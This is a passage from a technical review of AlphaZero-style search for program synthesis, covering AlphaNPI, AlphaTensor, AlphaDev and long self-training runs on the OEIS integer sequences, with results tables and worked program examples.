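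After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted experts' moves better, but the self-taught player overtook it within a day. Search remained important after training. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, reached a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Without search, its network was rated 3,055 when it always played the most probable move.

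Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, generalised AlphaGo Zero's method and called the result AlphaZero. They allowed for draws and removed features that relied on the symmetry of the Go board. AlphaGo Zero used a new network for its self-play games only after that network had beaten the old one by a set margin, whereas AlphaZero always plays with the latest weights. With 5,000 of Google's specialised processors generating games, AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training. In a 100-game match it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

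### When the moves are program symbols

In self-play, both sides are equally strong and improve at the same pace, so the network gets plenty of wins and losses at every stage of training. The difficulty of a synthesis target, however, stays fixed. Gauthier and Urban give this as the reason why rewards are rare in their setting and why they need hindsight relabelling.

Rare rewards disable the search as well as the training. If every program tried so far has scored zero and the network has learned to predict zero everywhere, all the Q values are equal, and the formula above selects the move with the largest P / (1 + N) in each simulation. The number of times each move is tried then stays roughly proportional to P, so the search returns the network's own probabilities and training on them changes nothing.

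A single wrong symbol also usually breaks a program, whereas a Go player can make several weak moves and still win if the opponent makes worse ones.

Program search is easier than Go in one respect, because a partial program needs only one good continuation, while a Go move has to hold up against the opponent's best reply. An average over many continuations is therefore a sensible way to judge a Go move, but it can undervalue a partial program. Suppose the search has tried ten continuations, of which nine failed (−1) and one succeeded (+1). The plain average is −0.8, which makes the partial program look unpromising. AlphaNPI instead weights each value v in proportion to eᵛ, which raises the average to about −0.1. AlphaTensor similarly replaces the mean with an optimistic estimate of the final score.

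| | AlphaNPI | AlphaTensor | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | features of the list or puzzle, and the program being executed | the part of the calculation still to be covered | the program so far, and the contents of memory and registers |
| Move | a basic action or a learned subprogram | one multiplication | one processor instruction |
| Reward | 1 if the result passes a test, otherwise 0 | −1 per move, plus a penalty for not finishing | correctness on test inputs, with a penalty for length or running time |
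| Extra help | a list of subprograms, with tests and levels | 5 million random problems with solutions | rules that remove redundant instructions |

### AlphaNPI and its given subprograms

A neural programmer-interpreter is a network that carries out a program step by step instead of writing it as text. At each step, it observes its surroundings, then takes an action, calls another program or stops. Earlier versions learned from execution traces, which are records of every step in a correct run. *Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning* (Pierrot, Ligner and colleagues, 2019) replaced the traces with an AlphaZero-style search and a test of the final result.

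Their main task was bubble sort, which passes through a list repeatedly and swaps neighbors that are in the wrong order. The basic actions move two pointers along the list, swap the numbers they point at, or stop. The network's only inputs are those two numbers and a few flags, one of which indicates whether the list is already sorted.

The user also specifies six programs to learn, arranged in three levels. The first level contains small steps such as "compare and swap", the second a full pass through the list and a return to the start, and the third the whole sort. Each program has a test for success and a condition for when it may run. AlphaNPI starts with the first level and moves to the next once its average reward on every program in the current level exceeds 0.97. It can then use the learned programs as single moves.

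This list of subprograms replaces the opponent, because it keeps the next task easy enough to learn. According to Pierrot and colleagues, sorting n numbers takes about 5n² basic actions but only 2n calls to the two second-level programs. For seven numbers, that is about 245 actions compared with 14 calls. When they removed the subprograms and trained AlphaNPI on lists of up to four numbers, it sorted 42 percent of four-number lists and 1 percent of six-number lists.

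With the subprograms, the system trained on lists of two to seven numbers. Using search, it then sorted 95 percent of 60-number lists and 40 percent of 100-number lists. Without search, the network sorted 40 percent of the 60-number lists and 10 percent of the 100-number lists. A recursive version, in which programs can call themselves on a shorter list, sorted every 100-number test list with search and 10 percent without it.

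The system also learned the Tower of Hanoi from puzzles with two disks, and its behavior on larger ones can be proved correct. The network observes five yes-or-no features, which have the same values at the start of any puzzle with two or more disks. A trained agent that solves two disks with a particular sequence of eight actions, two of which are calls to itself, will therefore repeat that sequence on larger puzzles, and by induction it solves puzzles of any size. The proof applies only to agents that learn this sequence, which Pierrot and colleagues encouraged by penalizing solutions that were not recursive.

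AlphaNPI started without examples of correct runs, but people had already broken the problem into parts. Finding such parts is much of the work of programming, and the OEIS system is given no comparable breakdown of its targets. Ordinary language models now write bubble sort and the Tower of Hanoi solution on request, so AlphaNPI is obsolete as a way of producing such programs.

### AlphaTensor and its synthetic demonstrations

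Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices in the usual way takes eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. Applied first to 2 × 2 blocks and then within them, it multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues turned the search for such methods into a game in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (2022).

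The game starts with a tensor, here a three-dimensional grid of zeros and ones. It records which entries of the two matrices to multiply and where in the result to add each product. A move consists of three lists of coefficients. The first two specify the combinations of entries to multiply, and the third specifies how the product contributes to the result. The game subtracts the move's contribution from the grid, and the player wins when every entry in the grid is zero.

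Each move is one multiplication, so a shorter game gives a faster algorithm. A finished game also proves that the algorithm is correct for all matrices, whereas the OEIS checker only confirms that a program matches a finite list of terms.

For 4 × 4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0, each move has 48 coefficients, so there are 2⁴⁸, or about 3 × 10¹⁴, possible moves. AlphaTensor therefore searches only among moves sampled from its network.

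The player receives a reward of −1 for each move and a further penalty if it reaches the move limit without finishing. This penalty is based on an upper bound for the number of multiplications still needed, so a nearly finished attempt can score better than a poor one. The learner therefore gets more information than a pass-or-fail check would provide.

Synthetic demonstrations also help. Breaking a tensor into a small number of moves is very hard, but it is easy to create a tensor with a known solution by adding up the contributions of randomly chosen moves. Fawzi and colleagues generated 5 million pairs of tensors and solutions this way, and trained the network both to imitate them and to improve at the real game. Training on both worked substantially better than training on either alone, even though random tensors have different properties from those for matrix multiplication.

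These demonstrations resemble hindsight relabelling, since a random set of moves is a correct answer to whatever problem it solves. Random programs could likewise serve as examples, with each program's output as its target. Gauthier and Urban, however, keep only programs whose outputs appear in the encyclopedia.

Fawzi and colleagues describe AlphaTensor as trained from scratch. This is fair in the sense that it used no human-designed algorithms as training data, but it was trained partly by imitation, on problems whose solutions were already known. It also received a lot of mathematical help. For example, it played the same problem in about 100,000 equivalent forms and needed to find a short solution in only one.

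After a week of training with 1,600 machines playing games, AlphaTensor multiplied 4 × 4 matrices modulo 2 with 47 multiplications, two fewer than Strassen's method. In ordinary arithmetic, it reduced the number of multiplications for a 4 × 5 matrix times a 5 × 5 matrix from 80 to 76. It didn't get below 49 for 4 × 4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic, but it found more than 14,000 essentially different methods that use 49.

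The number of steps in the 47-multiplication method grows roughly as N^2.778 when the method is applied recursively to very large N × N matrices. By 2022, theorists already had methods with exponents near 2.37, but those were not practical, and AlphaTensor searched for practical ones.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to code and an automatic evaluator scores them. It went further than the earlier AI system by finding a method that multiplies 4 × 4 matrices of real or complex numbers using 48 multiplications.

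### AlphaDev and the comparison with stochastic search

In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues applied the same approach to short sorting routines. Their system, AlphaDev, writes programs one instruction at a time in assembly language, the human-readable form of a processor's instructions. It runs the unfinished program on test inputs and gives the network the instructions and the resulting contents of memory. For routines that sort three numbers, the test inputs cover every possible order. The reward combines correctness with either program length or measured running time.

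| Routine | AlphaDev's instructions | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Sort exactly 3 numbers | 17 | 18 |
| Sort exactly 4 numbers | 28 | 28 |
| Sort exactly 5 numbers | 42 | 46 |
| Sort up to 3 numbers | 21 | 33 |
| Sort up to 4 numbers | 37 | 66 |
| Sort up to 5 numbers | 63 | 115 |

AlphaDev saved one instruction by removing a redundant comparison. At one point in the standard routine for three numbers A, B and C, an earlier step has already ensured that B is no larger than C, but the routine still computes the smallest of all three. AlphaDev's version computes only the smaller of A and B, which must be the same number.

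The routines for sorting three, four and five numbers became part of a standard C++ library. They made sorting five numbers up to 70 percent faster and sorting more than 250,000 numbers about 1.7 percent faster.

For three numbers, Mankowitz and colleagues also proved that 17 instructions is the minimum. They used brute force with pruning rules to rule out about 10³² shorter programs in a little over three days. The same check was infeasible for four numbers.

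AlphaDev started with random weights and an empty program, and it trained without human-written sorting routines. However, people chose the subset of instructions and ruled out redundant choices, for example by requiring the program to read memory locations in order. Of the three systems, AlphaDev comes closest to starting from nothing, but each run had one narrow target.

To measure what learning contributed, the researchers compared AlphaDev with a stochastic search, which makes random edits to a program and mostly keeps those that improve it. The search used the same instructions and tests as AlphaDev, and at least as much computing power and time. Starting from an empty program, it failed to find the shortest sorting routine for three, four or five numbers and found no working routine for lists of varying length. It tried up to 31 trillion programs, while AlphaDev needed at most 12 million.

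When the stochastic search started from a near-optimal human routine instead, it matched AlphaDev on the fixed-length sorts and used less computation. AlphaDev still found faster programs for lists of varying length, but that comparison is less even. Measuring running time after every edit would have been too slow, so the stochastic search optimised program length, which is a poor guide to speed in programs with branches. The experiment is good evidence for using a learned search when no working program exists yet, but weaker evidence for using one to improve an existing program.

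Language models now do this kind of low-level optimisation as well. AlphaEvolve sped up a matrix multiplication routine used to train Google's Gemini models by 23 percent on average.

### Strong play and exact play

Programs have to be exactly right, so it matters whether AlphaZero's training produces exact answers even in games. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) tested this on Connect Four and Chomp, two games for which a computer can work out the best moves. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a grid together with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the poisoned top-left square loses.

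The researchers trained three networks per setting and compared 60 games of self-play with perfect play. They then repeated the training with an extra signal from the solver indicating the best moves.

| Game | Best moves, standard training | Flawless games | Best moves, with solver's help | Flawless games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 94.8% | 34 of 60 |
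| Chomp, 10 × 11 | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 100% | 60 of 60 |

With standard training, the first mistake in Chomp on these boards was always the opening move. The sample games that Kong and colleagues show on square boards were perfect. Square Chomp has a simple winning strategy of taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned one and then mirroring the opponent. The player that was flawless on the 10 × 11 board still found the best move in only 83 percent of randomly chosen positions, so it had not learned the whole game.

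The labels may cause part of the problem. In Connect Four, players won from 14 percent of the positions that were lost against perfect play, because their opponents also made mistakes. The network then learned to rate these positions as good.

Training used 7,000 games for Chomp and 14,000 for Connect Four, far fewer than AlphaZero used, so the results provide little evidence about what longer training would achieve. Kong and colleagues warn against applying the results to other games.

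These problems apply only partly to program synthesis. If a policy chose each of a program's 17 symbols correctly 78.5 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would write the whole program correctly about once in 61 attempts. A game player gets one attempt at each move, but a synthesis system can make thousands of attempts and let the checker discard the failures. An inexact policy is therefore less of a handicap in program search, as long as its probability of finding a solution isn't too small. The labelling problem also doesn't arise, because no opponent's mistake can make a wrong program pass the check.

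### What the OEIS work kept and dropped

Gauthier and Urban kept AlphaGo Zero's random start, its alternation of search and training, its policy-guided tree and the noise that keeps the search varied. They dropped its value estimates, so nothing their 2022 search finds changes the route of later simulations, except that the search can't add the same stack twice. *Alien Coding* calls this earlier method Monte Carlo tree search, but the method lacks the value averaging that makes AlphaGo Zero's search strong.

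The training labels changed too. AlphaGo Zero improves its policy through search and learns from both lost and won games. The OEIS network learns only from programs that passed the checker, so the checker, rather than the search, improves its policy.

From 2023, the systems also stopped using a search tree. *Alien Coding* uses beam search, the usual way to get several candidate translations from a translation network. The network writes the program one symbol at a time, and after each symbol the search keeps only the 240 most probable partial programs.

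The main weakness of beam search is that it cannot find a program once it has dropped the program's first symbols. Suppose that for some target the network gives the first symbol a probability of 0.5 for J (loop), 0.3 for N (loop2) and 0.2 for D (addition). A beam of width two keeps J and N and drops D. If the best continuations are then J B with a probability of 0.20 and N B with 0.18, it keeps those two. The program for the factorials plus one starts with D B, so the search can no longer find it, even if the network is certain that B follows D, which would give D B a probability of 0.20 as well. Levin tree search would find it eventually.

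Beam search also loses a source of accidental solutions. The 2022 system built programs from the inside out, so many intermediate fragments were complete programs that the checker could test. The newer notation puts the operator first, so a fragment such as J B can't run until its missing arguments are filled in.

In return, the system covers far more targets. An iteration of the 2022 main run searched for programs for 160 sequences, while the beam search proposes 240 programs for each of the 351,663 sequences in the encyclopedia, or 84.4 million in all. Many are duplicates, and in one iteration only 13.4 million were distinct. Generating the programs took two to eight hours on two graphics processors, and checking them took at most about ten minutes on 18 ordinary processors. *Alien Coding* also switched to a larger and quite different network, so its higher totals don't show how much beam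 search contributed.

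## Long runs from random programs on integer sequences

Since 2022, Gauthier, Urban and their colleagues have run the loop on the encyclopedia several times, for up to three months at a time. Each run began with random programs and solved many sequences within a few iterations. The runs differ mainly in how much progress slowed after that.

### The tree-network runs of 2022

An early version of the system had a more lenient checker. Gauthier (2022), in *Program Synthesis for the OEIS*, counted a sequence as solved if a program reproduced its first sixteen terms, and treated sequences that shared those terms as one. The language had thirteen symbols because it did not yet include loop2. Each iteration ran 240 ten-minute tree searches, each with a random target.

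To avoid building the same thing twice, that search ran every fragment on 31 test inputs, grouped the fragments with identical outputs, and kept one representative of each group. For instance, x + x and 2 × x belong to the same group. The approximately 10.5 million programs with up to five constants and variables fall into only 41,832 groups.

The search solved 5,247 sequences with random weights. The total rose to 37,400 after 11 rounds of training. A run three times as long ended with 43,834, only 17 percent more. An exact check reduced this final total to 43,516, because the system had provisionally accepted any number too large for a 63-bit integer. The work took about a week.

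Gauthier also tested whether the trained network could solve sequences again. He picked 100 sequences at random from those solved after 11 rounds and ran one search of up to ten minutes on each. The searches solved only 60 of them, in an average of 119 seconds. The loop still has the other solutions stored in a table, but a network that fails on 40 percent of its training material is a weak guide for searches on harder sequences.

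Checking only sixteen terms was not enough. One program matched the first sixteen Fibonacci numbers and then gave 145 instead of 144. Gauthier and Urban therefore required programs in their main run to match every listed term, and they also added loop2 to the language. The stricter requirement is one reason the main run's total, 27,987 sequences, is lower than the earlier run's.

The main run used a tree neural network and 25 rounds of training, and took less than 100 CPU days. Each of the 26 search phases consisted of 160 ten-minute searches, or 1,600 minutes of processor time, so searching took about 29 of those days.

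| Rounds of training so far | Newly solved sequences | Search time per new solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 993 | 97 seconds |
| 1 | 8,438 | 11 seconds |
| 18 | 133 | 12 minutes |
| 25 | 187 | 8.6 minutes |

The first round of training made the search more than eight times as productive. By the end of the run, finding a new solution took about 45 times as much search time as it had after that first round. The solution counts also fluctuate, partly because every iteration picks new targets at random.

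### Why the first round of training helps so much

An untrained search that builds a million partial programs will spend most of its time on programs of about six or seven symbols, because there are about 290,000 ways to make up to six legal choices and 3.2 million ways to make up to seven. If training narrows each choice to about two likely symbols, the same million partial programs reach a depth of about twenty symbols, which is enough for most of the solutions in the main run.

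Training also makes the searches differ from one another. With an untrained policy, 160 searches, each with a different target, build many of the same short programs. A trained policy's choices depend on the target, so the checker gets a wider variety of programs to compare with the encyclopedia.

The encyclopedia itself contributes too, because many of its entries come in families. Moreira and Stubbs, who translated the run's 27,987 programs into the proof language Lean, print the one for A011000:

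loop(((2 × loop(x × y, 2 + 2, x) − x) div y) + x, x, 1)

The inner loop multiplies the running value u by 1, 2, 3 and 4, which gives 24u. Doubling that and subtracting u gives 47u. In step n, the outer loop replaces u with u + 47u/n. Starting from 1, this produces 1, 48, 1,176 and so on, which are the numbers of ways to choose 47 things from 47, 48, 49 and so on. The encyclopedia has separate entries for choosing 46 things and for choosing 48. Once the policy has learned the outer loop, it only has to find a new way to write the constant to solve a neighboring entry.

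Such families are easy gains, and the system uses up many of them early. That would produce a steep rise followed by a slowdown even if the network kept learning at the same pace.

### From 28,000 to 130,000 sequences

In 2023, *Alien Coding* reported three longer runs. The first used the tree network again for 500 iterations, and by the end was finding only about five new solutions per iteration. If its iterations were the same size as in the 2022 run, each new solution at that point took more than five hours of search time. Running the same system twenty times as long evidently wasn't a good way to solve many more sequences.

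The other two runs used the translation network with beam search.

| Run | Search | Length | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree network, 2022 | 160 tree searches per iteration | 25 rounds of training, under 100 CPU days | 993 solved, then 9,431, finally 27,987 |
| Tree network, 2023 | tree search | 500 iterations | about 5 new solutions per iteration at the end |
| Basic translation run | beam search over the whole encyclopedia | 100 iterations | 46,707 solved; under 200 new per iteration after iteration 37 |
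| Extended translation run | beam search over the whole encyclopedia | 190 iterations, three months | more than 78,000 solved; rarely under 200 new per iteration |

The basic run made most of its progress early. It found fewer than 200 solutions in each of its last 63 iterations, or at most about 12,600 in total. It must therefore have solved at least 34,000 sequences in the first 37 iterations, an average of more than 900 per iteration.

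The extended run averaged about 410 new solutions per iteration. It completed 190 iterations in three months, so each took a little over eleven hours. Even at 200 new solutions per iteration, the system solved a new sequence every three or four minutes. When the beam search proposes 84.4 million programs in an iteration and solves 200 new sequences, it proposes about 422,000 programs for each new sequence it solves.

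All the runs together solved 84,587 sequences, about 24 percent of the March 2022 encyclopedia. The extended run, the strongest, solved more than 78,000 of these, so the other runs solved roughly 6,000 that it missed. This gap fits the model in which learning some solutions makes others less likely, but differences in search method or chance could also explain it.

The electricity for such a run is cheap by the standards of AI research. A machine with a few graphics processors draws perhaps one to two kilowatts, which comes to 2,200 to 4,400 kilowatt-hours over three months. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost $440 to $880, not counting the hardware or the researchers' time.

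By March 2025, according to Gauthier and Urban, the total had passed 130,000 sequences, equivalent to about 37 percent of the 2022 encyclopedia, and the system had produced millions of programs. LODA, a volunteer computing project that uses a different search method, has a collection of similar size, according to its announcement *150,000 Programs Milestone Reached*.

### Longer programs and faster programs

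In the translation runs, the stored programs grew longer on average, while those stored for their speed became faster. The smallest known program for any one sequence can only get shorter, so the increase in average length must have come from newly solved sequences that needed longer programs than the earlier ones.

The same effect applies to the fastest programs, since newly solved sequences may well need more computation. Their average running time fell anyway, so improvements to old solutions must have outweighed any slow new ones. Much of the work in a late iteration therefore goes into sequences the system has already solved, which a count of new solutions doesn't show.

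The longest solution Gauthier and Urban found in the 2022 run is an extreme example of a program that could still be shortened. It generated the sequence x⁴ + 324 by computing x⁴ with six symbols and then adding 1 to it 324 times, for a total size of 654. Before the run ended, the system had found how to write 324 with twelve symbols, as 3⁴ × 4. Replacing the additions with this expression gives a program of size 19.

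Some programs found late were also surprisingly roundabout. After 18 rounds of training, the smallest of the 133 new solutions had 25 symbols, and there are on the order of 10^25 programs of that size. This smallest solution computes the natural logarithm of a whole number, rounded down.

The language has no logarithms or fractions, so the program counts Fibonacci numbers instead. Its outer loop goes through the whole numbers and divides each by the next Fibonacci number, which an inner loop2 computes. The quotient is 0 until the two are equal and then 1. The program adds the quotient to a counter that starts at 1, so the counter goes up by one at 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55 and so on. The last step subtracts 1 and halves the result, so the output goes up at every second Fibonacci number, such as 3, 8, 21 and 55.

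The logarithm passes 1, 2, 3 and 4 at the same whole numbers where the program's output increases. They agree this far because the logarithm goes up by one whenever its input becomes e ≈ 2.718 times as large, and each Fibonacci number is about 2.618 times the one two places earlier. The program's next increase comes at 144, but the logarithm doesn't reach 5 until 149, so the program is wrong from 144 to 148. It goes wrong again later for longer stretches. It still counts as a verified solution because the list in the encyclopedia ends before the first mistake.

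The system reused some solutions inside programs for other sequences. Gauthier and Urban found the Fibonacci program in 134 other programs, the program for x to the power x in 74, and the test for primes in 28. The system could not name these pieces, so it wrote them out in full each time.

### Twenty-four programs for the primes

The primes matter more than most targets because many other sequences depend on them. When Gauthier counted the words in 346,294 of the encyclopedia's short descriptions, "prime" and "primes" were the most common, with 69,956 occurrences. A slow prime test may use up the time limit of a longer program that contains it, so a faster test can allow the search to solve new sequences.

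The encyclopedia lists the first 58 primes, up to 271. The test that the system found in the 2022 main run is

(loop(x × y, x, x) mod (1 + x)) mod 2,

which gives 1 if 1 + x is prime and 0 otherwise. For x = 4, the loop multiplies 4 by 1, 2, 3 and 4, which gives 96. Dividing 96 by 5 leaves a remainder of 1, so 5 is prime. For x = 5, the loop gives 600, which is divisible by 6, so 6 isn't prime.

The test takes x multiplications for each candidate, so going through all the candidates up to 271 once takes 36,585 multiplications. The time limit for 58 terms was 2.9 milliseconds, which leaves about 79 nanoseconds per multiplication. More time alone wouldn't have helped, because the products also grow too large. The product for 271 has more than 540 digits, and the checker's bound of 10^285 would have stopped the program at 161.

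The earlier version of the system had found a cheaper method. It kept a number n if n divides 2ⁿ − 2, which is true of every prime by a theorem of Pierre de Fermat. Gauthier gives the program in a form equivalent to

compr(loop((x + 1) × 2, x, 2) mod (x + 2), x) + 2.

The inner loop starts at 2 and repeatedly adds 1 and doubles, which gives 2, 6, 14, 30 and 62, the values of 2ⁿ − 2 for n = 2 to 6. The program keeps n if n divides 2ⁿ − 2. It therefore keeps 2, 3 and 5, which divide 2, 6 and 30, and rejects 4 and 6, which don't divide 14 and 62. The program needs about as many steps as the factorial test, but its largest number for 271 has only 82 digits.

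Fermat's test also accepts some numbers that aren't prime, the first of which is 341 (11 × 31). The program therefore lists 68 primes correctly before its first mistake. That is ten more than the encyclopedia lists, so even a checker that compares all the listed terms can't distinguish this program from a correct one.

In the later runs, the system found a program for the primes within the limits and then kept improving on it. *Alien Coding* traces 24 programs for the primes that replaced one another over the iterations. The system kept only the smallest and the fastest program, so a new program had to be smaller than the smallest or faster than the fastest to replace one of them.

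Such improvements could be large. A number that isn't prime has a divisor greater than 1 and no larger than its square root, so a test that tries possible divisors can stop there. For 271, that means trying numbers up to 16 instead of multiplying 270 numbers together. Over all the candidates up to 271, the total falls from 36,585 steps to about 3,000, and none of the numbers has more than three digits. But stopping at the square root takes extra symbols, so a faster program may well be longer.

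The series also shows that a solved target remains useful for training. Each replacement gives the network a new example for an important sequence, and the network can then reuse the improvement in programs for related sequences. But the loop keeps a slightly wrong test over a correct one if the wrong test is faster and makes its first mistake after 271.

### Packing two numbers into one

The language lets a loop keep track of at most two numbers, but many calculations need three. The system got around this limit by packing two numbers into one. *Alien Coding* describes this technique, which nobody had built into the language.

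The idea resembles writing two numbers side by side. Multiplying 7 by 1,000 and adding 42 gives 7,042. Dividing that by 1,000 gives back the 7, with a remainder of 42. This works as long as the second number is smaller than the multiplier, and the language has all the necessary operations.

The tribonacci numbers 1, 2, 4, 7, 13, 24 are a good illustration. Each is the sum of the three before it (the sequence can start with 0 and 1, followed by the 1 above), so a program that follows this rule has to remember three numbers. The program below, written here as an example, does it with two running values:

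loop2(x + y div x + y mod x, x × (x + y div x + y mod x) + y div x, x, 1, 1)

The first running value, x, holds the newest number. The second, y, stores the two numbers before it as x times the more recent one plus the older one. Dividing y by x therefore gives the more recent number as the quotient and the older one as the remainder.

| Step | x | y | y div x | y mod x | Sum of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
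| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 30 | 4 | 2 | 13 |
| 4 | 13 | 95 | 7 | 4 | 24 |

At step 3, for example, x is 7 and y is 30. Since 30 = 4 × 7 + 2, the three numbers are 7, 4 and 2, and their sum is 13. The new y has to encode 7 and 4, so it becomes 7 × 13 + 4 = 95. The remainder always recovers the oldest of the three numbers correctly because that number is smaller than the newest.

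Packing makes programs longer and their numbers larger. The packed number has about twice as many digits as the numbers inside it, so the bound of 10^285 stops such a program once its values reach about 143 digits. The added length is a more serious problem because each extra symbol makes a program harder to find. The example has 28 symbols, and a loop with three running values would need far fewer.

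Packing shows that the designers' choice of language affects which solutions are easy but does not fully determine what the system can do. It also suggests how a long run might speed up again after a slow period. The first program that uses packing has to arise from a lucky combination of symbols, but its steps then become training examples, and the network can try packing on other sequences that need a third number.

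### How strong the case against a plateau is

*Alien Coding* presents the extended run as a challenge to the usual pattern, in which a self-training system improves for a while and then plateaus. The run does look different from the 500 iterations with the tree network, because after three months the system was still solving a couple of hundred new sequences in most iterations.

A steady number of new solutions per iteration isn't surprising in itself with so many targets. When the run had solved 78,000 sequences, almost 274,000 were left. At 200 new solutions per iteration, an average unsolved sequence had about a 1 in 1,370 chance of being solved in the next iteration. If that chance stayed the same, solving half of the remaining sequences would take about 950 iterations, or roughly 15 months at 11.5 hours each.

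Without further learning, the chance of solving a remaining sequence would fall, because the easier sequences are solved first. Under the power law that applies to repeated sampling from a fixed policy, the number of new solutions per iteration would fall by a little more than half each time the number of iterations doubled. A run that found 200 in iteration 190 would find about 90 in iteration 380. Such a slow decline can look almost flat over a few dozen iterations, so a clear test for further learning would need a much longer run.

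The researchers also changed the settings during the run. The clearest effect came from switching the checker, after which new solutions per iteration rose from 178 to 860. Part of that increase may be a one-time gain, if the new checker accepts programs that the network was already proposing. The run is therefore good evidence that researchers can keep a loop productive by stepping in when it slows, but weaker evidence that the loop would have stayed productive if left alone.

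Finding a steady number of new solutions per iteration can still take increasing amounts of computing power. In the tree-network run of 2022, the search time per iteration was fixed, so the search time per new solution depended only on how many were found. Training time can grow, however, because the number of examples increases with the number and length of the solutions. At the end of that run, the 27,987 solutions contained about 490,000 symbols, each of which is a training example. The first round had only 993 solutions to learn from, most of them probably short. If the network goes through all its examples the same number of times in every round, later rounds take longer.

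The amount of computation per iteration can also change in the translation runs. With a fixed width, the beam search proposes the same number of programs in each iteration, but longer programs take more steps to write, and a larger network needs more computation for each step. If an extended run kept finding 200 solutions per iteration while the computation per iteration doubled, it would become half as efficient, but a plot of solutions against iterations wouldn't show this. Comparing the runs with one another is even harder, because the tree network's 187 solutions in its last iteration came from 160 searches on CPUs, whereas 200 solutions in a translation run came from tens of millions of programs written on GPUs.

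The total rose from 84,587 sequences in January 2023 to more than 130,000 in March 2025, or by about 1,750 a month. The extended run would have added more than 12,000 a month at its usual pace and 200 sequences per iteration. The system may not have run continuously during those two years, so the difference can't be attributed to the loop alone.

Each of these curves also comes from a single run. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that runs with the same settings could end in complete success or complete failure, depending on whether a few lucky attempts came early enough. The OEIS runs have far more targets, which should average out much of the luck, but a single discovery, such as a fast prime test, could still affect many later solutions. Without repeated runs, we can't tell how much of the gap between 46,707 and 78,000 comes from the changed settings, the longer run or chance.

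## Controlled comparisons of the loop's parts

The long runs changed several settings along the way, so we can't tell from their growth curves how much each part of the loop contributes. Several smaller experiments each changed one part and kept the rest fixed. To interpret them, we first need to know how much two runs with the same settings differ.

### Chance and the choice of training programs

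In 2022, Gauthier and Urban ran the same set-up three times, each for five iterations, with two-minute searches instead of ten-minute ones. The sources of chance were the random targets, the network's initial weights, the noise in the policy and server speed, which affects what finishes within the time limit. A fourth run differed only in keeping a random program for training, instead of the smallest, when several programs solved a sequence.

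| Solved sequences after this many rounds of training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run 1 | 280 | 4,317 | 6,970 | 8,724 | 10,139 |
| Ordinary run 2 | 259 | 4,624 | 7,244 | 8,771 | 9,767 |
| Ordinary run 3 | 310 | 4,905 | 7,275 | 8,570 | 9,747 |
| Random solutions kept | 261 | 4,334 | 6,410 | 7,614 | 8,796 |

The three ordinary runs ended within 4 percent of one another, and the one with the fewest solutions after the first round of training finished with the most. The altered run ended about 10 percent below the lowest of them. A t-test comparing its final total with theirs gives about a 5 percent probability of such a large gap arising by chance. The experiment may also understate the benefit of small programs, because the tree search builds short programs first, so even a randomly chosen solution is usually short.

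Keeping the smallest program probably helps because the network then learns a consistent way of writing programs. A random choice teaches it many ways of writing the same thing, including unnecessary steps such as adding 0. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested this directly in DreamCoder, a program synthesizer that builds its own library of functions. They trained one network on randomly drawn programs and another only on the most probable program for each task. In 500 sampled programs, the rate of adding zero was 31.9 percent for the first network and 2.5 percent for the second. The second network also grouped sums the same way, as in 1 + (1 + 1), 97.9 percent of the time, compared with 55.8 percent for the first. This was a single training run on simple sums, but the same mechanism could explain the 10 percent loss on the integer sequences.

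### Solutions for sequences that no search was aiming at

None of these experiments turns off hindsight relabelling, so the evidence for it is indirect. In the last iteration of the main run, the system found 187 new solutions with only 160 targets. The run as a whole gives stronger evidence. Its 26 search phases had at most 4,160 different targets, but the system solved 27,987 sequences, so at least 23,827 of them (85 percent) were never the target of any search. A system that gave credit only for hitting the intended target could have solved at most 4,160 sequences with the same number of searches.

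Relabelling adds solutions to the total directly and also gives the network more examples to learn from, and this argument doesn't separate the two effects. An experiment could separate them by counting the accidental solutions but leaving them out of the training data. The argument gives no bound for the translation runs, because every sequence is a target in every iteration.

### Network size, language and selection rule

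*Alien Coding* reports a larger set of comparisons with the tree network. The first four rows of the table differ in the network's dimension, the length of the list of numbers it computes for each expression.

| Setting | Solved before training | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension 16 | 2,005 | 14,920 | 22,203 |
| Dimension 32 | 1,972 | 17,608 | 27,351 |
| Dimension 64, usual language | 2,017 | 18,156 | 28,463 |
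| Dimension 96 | 1,993 | 16,051 | 24,718 |
| Dimension 64, four operators | 1,157 | 7,096 | 9,965 |
| Dimension 64, extra constants | 1,763 | 18,690 | 28,794 |
| Dimension 96, local search, smallest and fastest programs | 3,771 | 20,434 | 30,344 |
| Same, smallest only | 3,725 | 20,501 | 31,520 |
| Same, fastest only | 3,716 | 21,021 | 31,421 |

Increasing the network's dimension from 64 to 96 reduced the total by 13 percent. The number of multiplications needed to evaluate each partial program grows roughly with the square of the dimension, so dimension 96 needs about 2.25 times as many as dimension 64. Because search time is fixed, the larger network can evaluate fewer partial programs.

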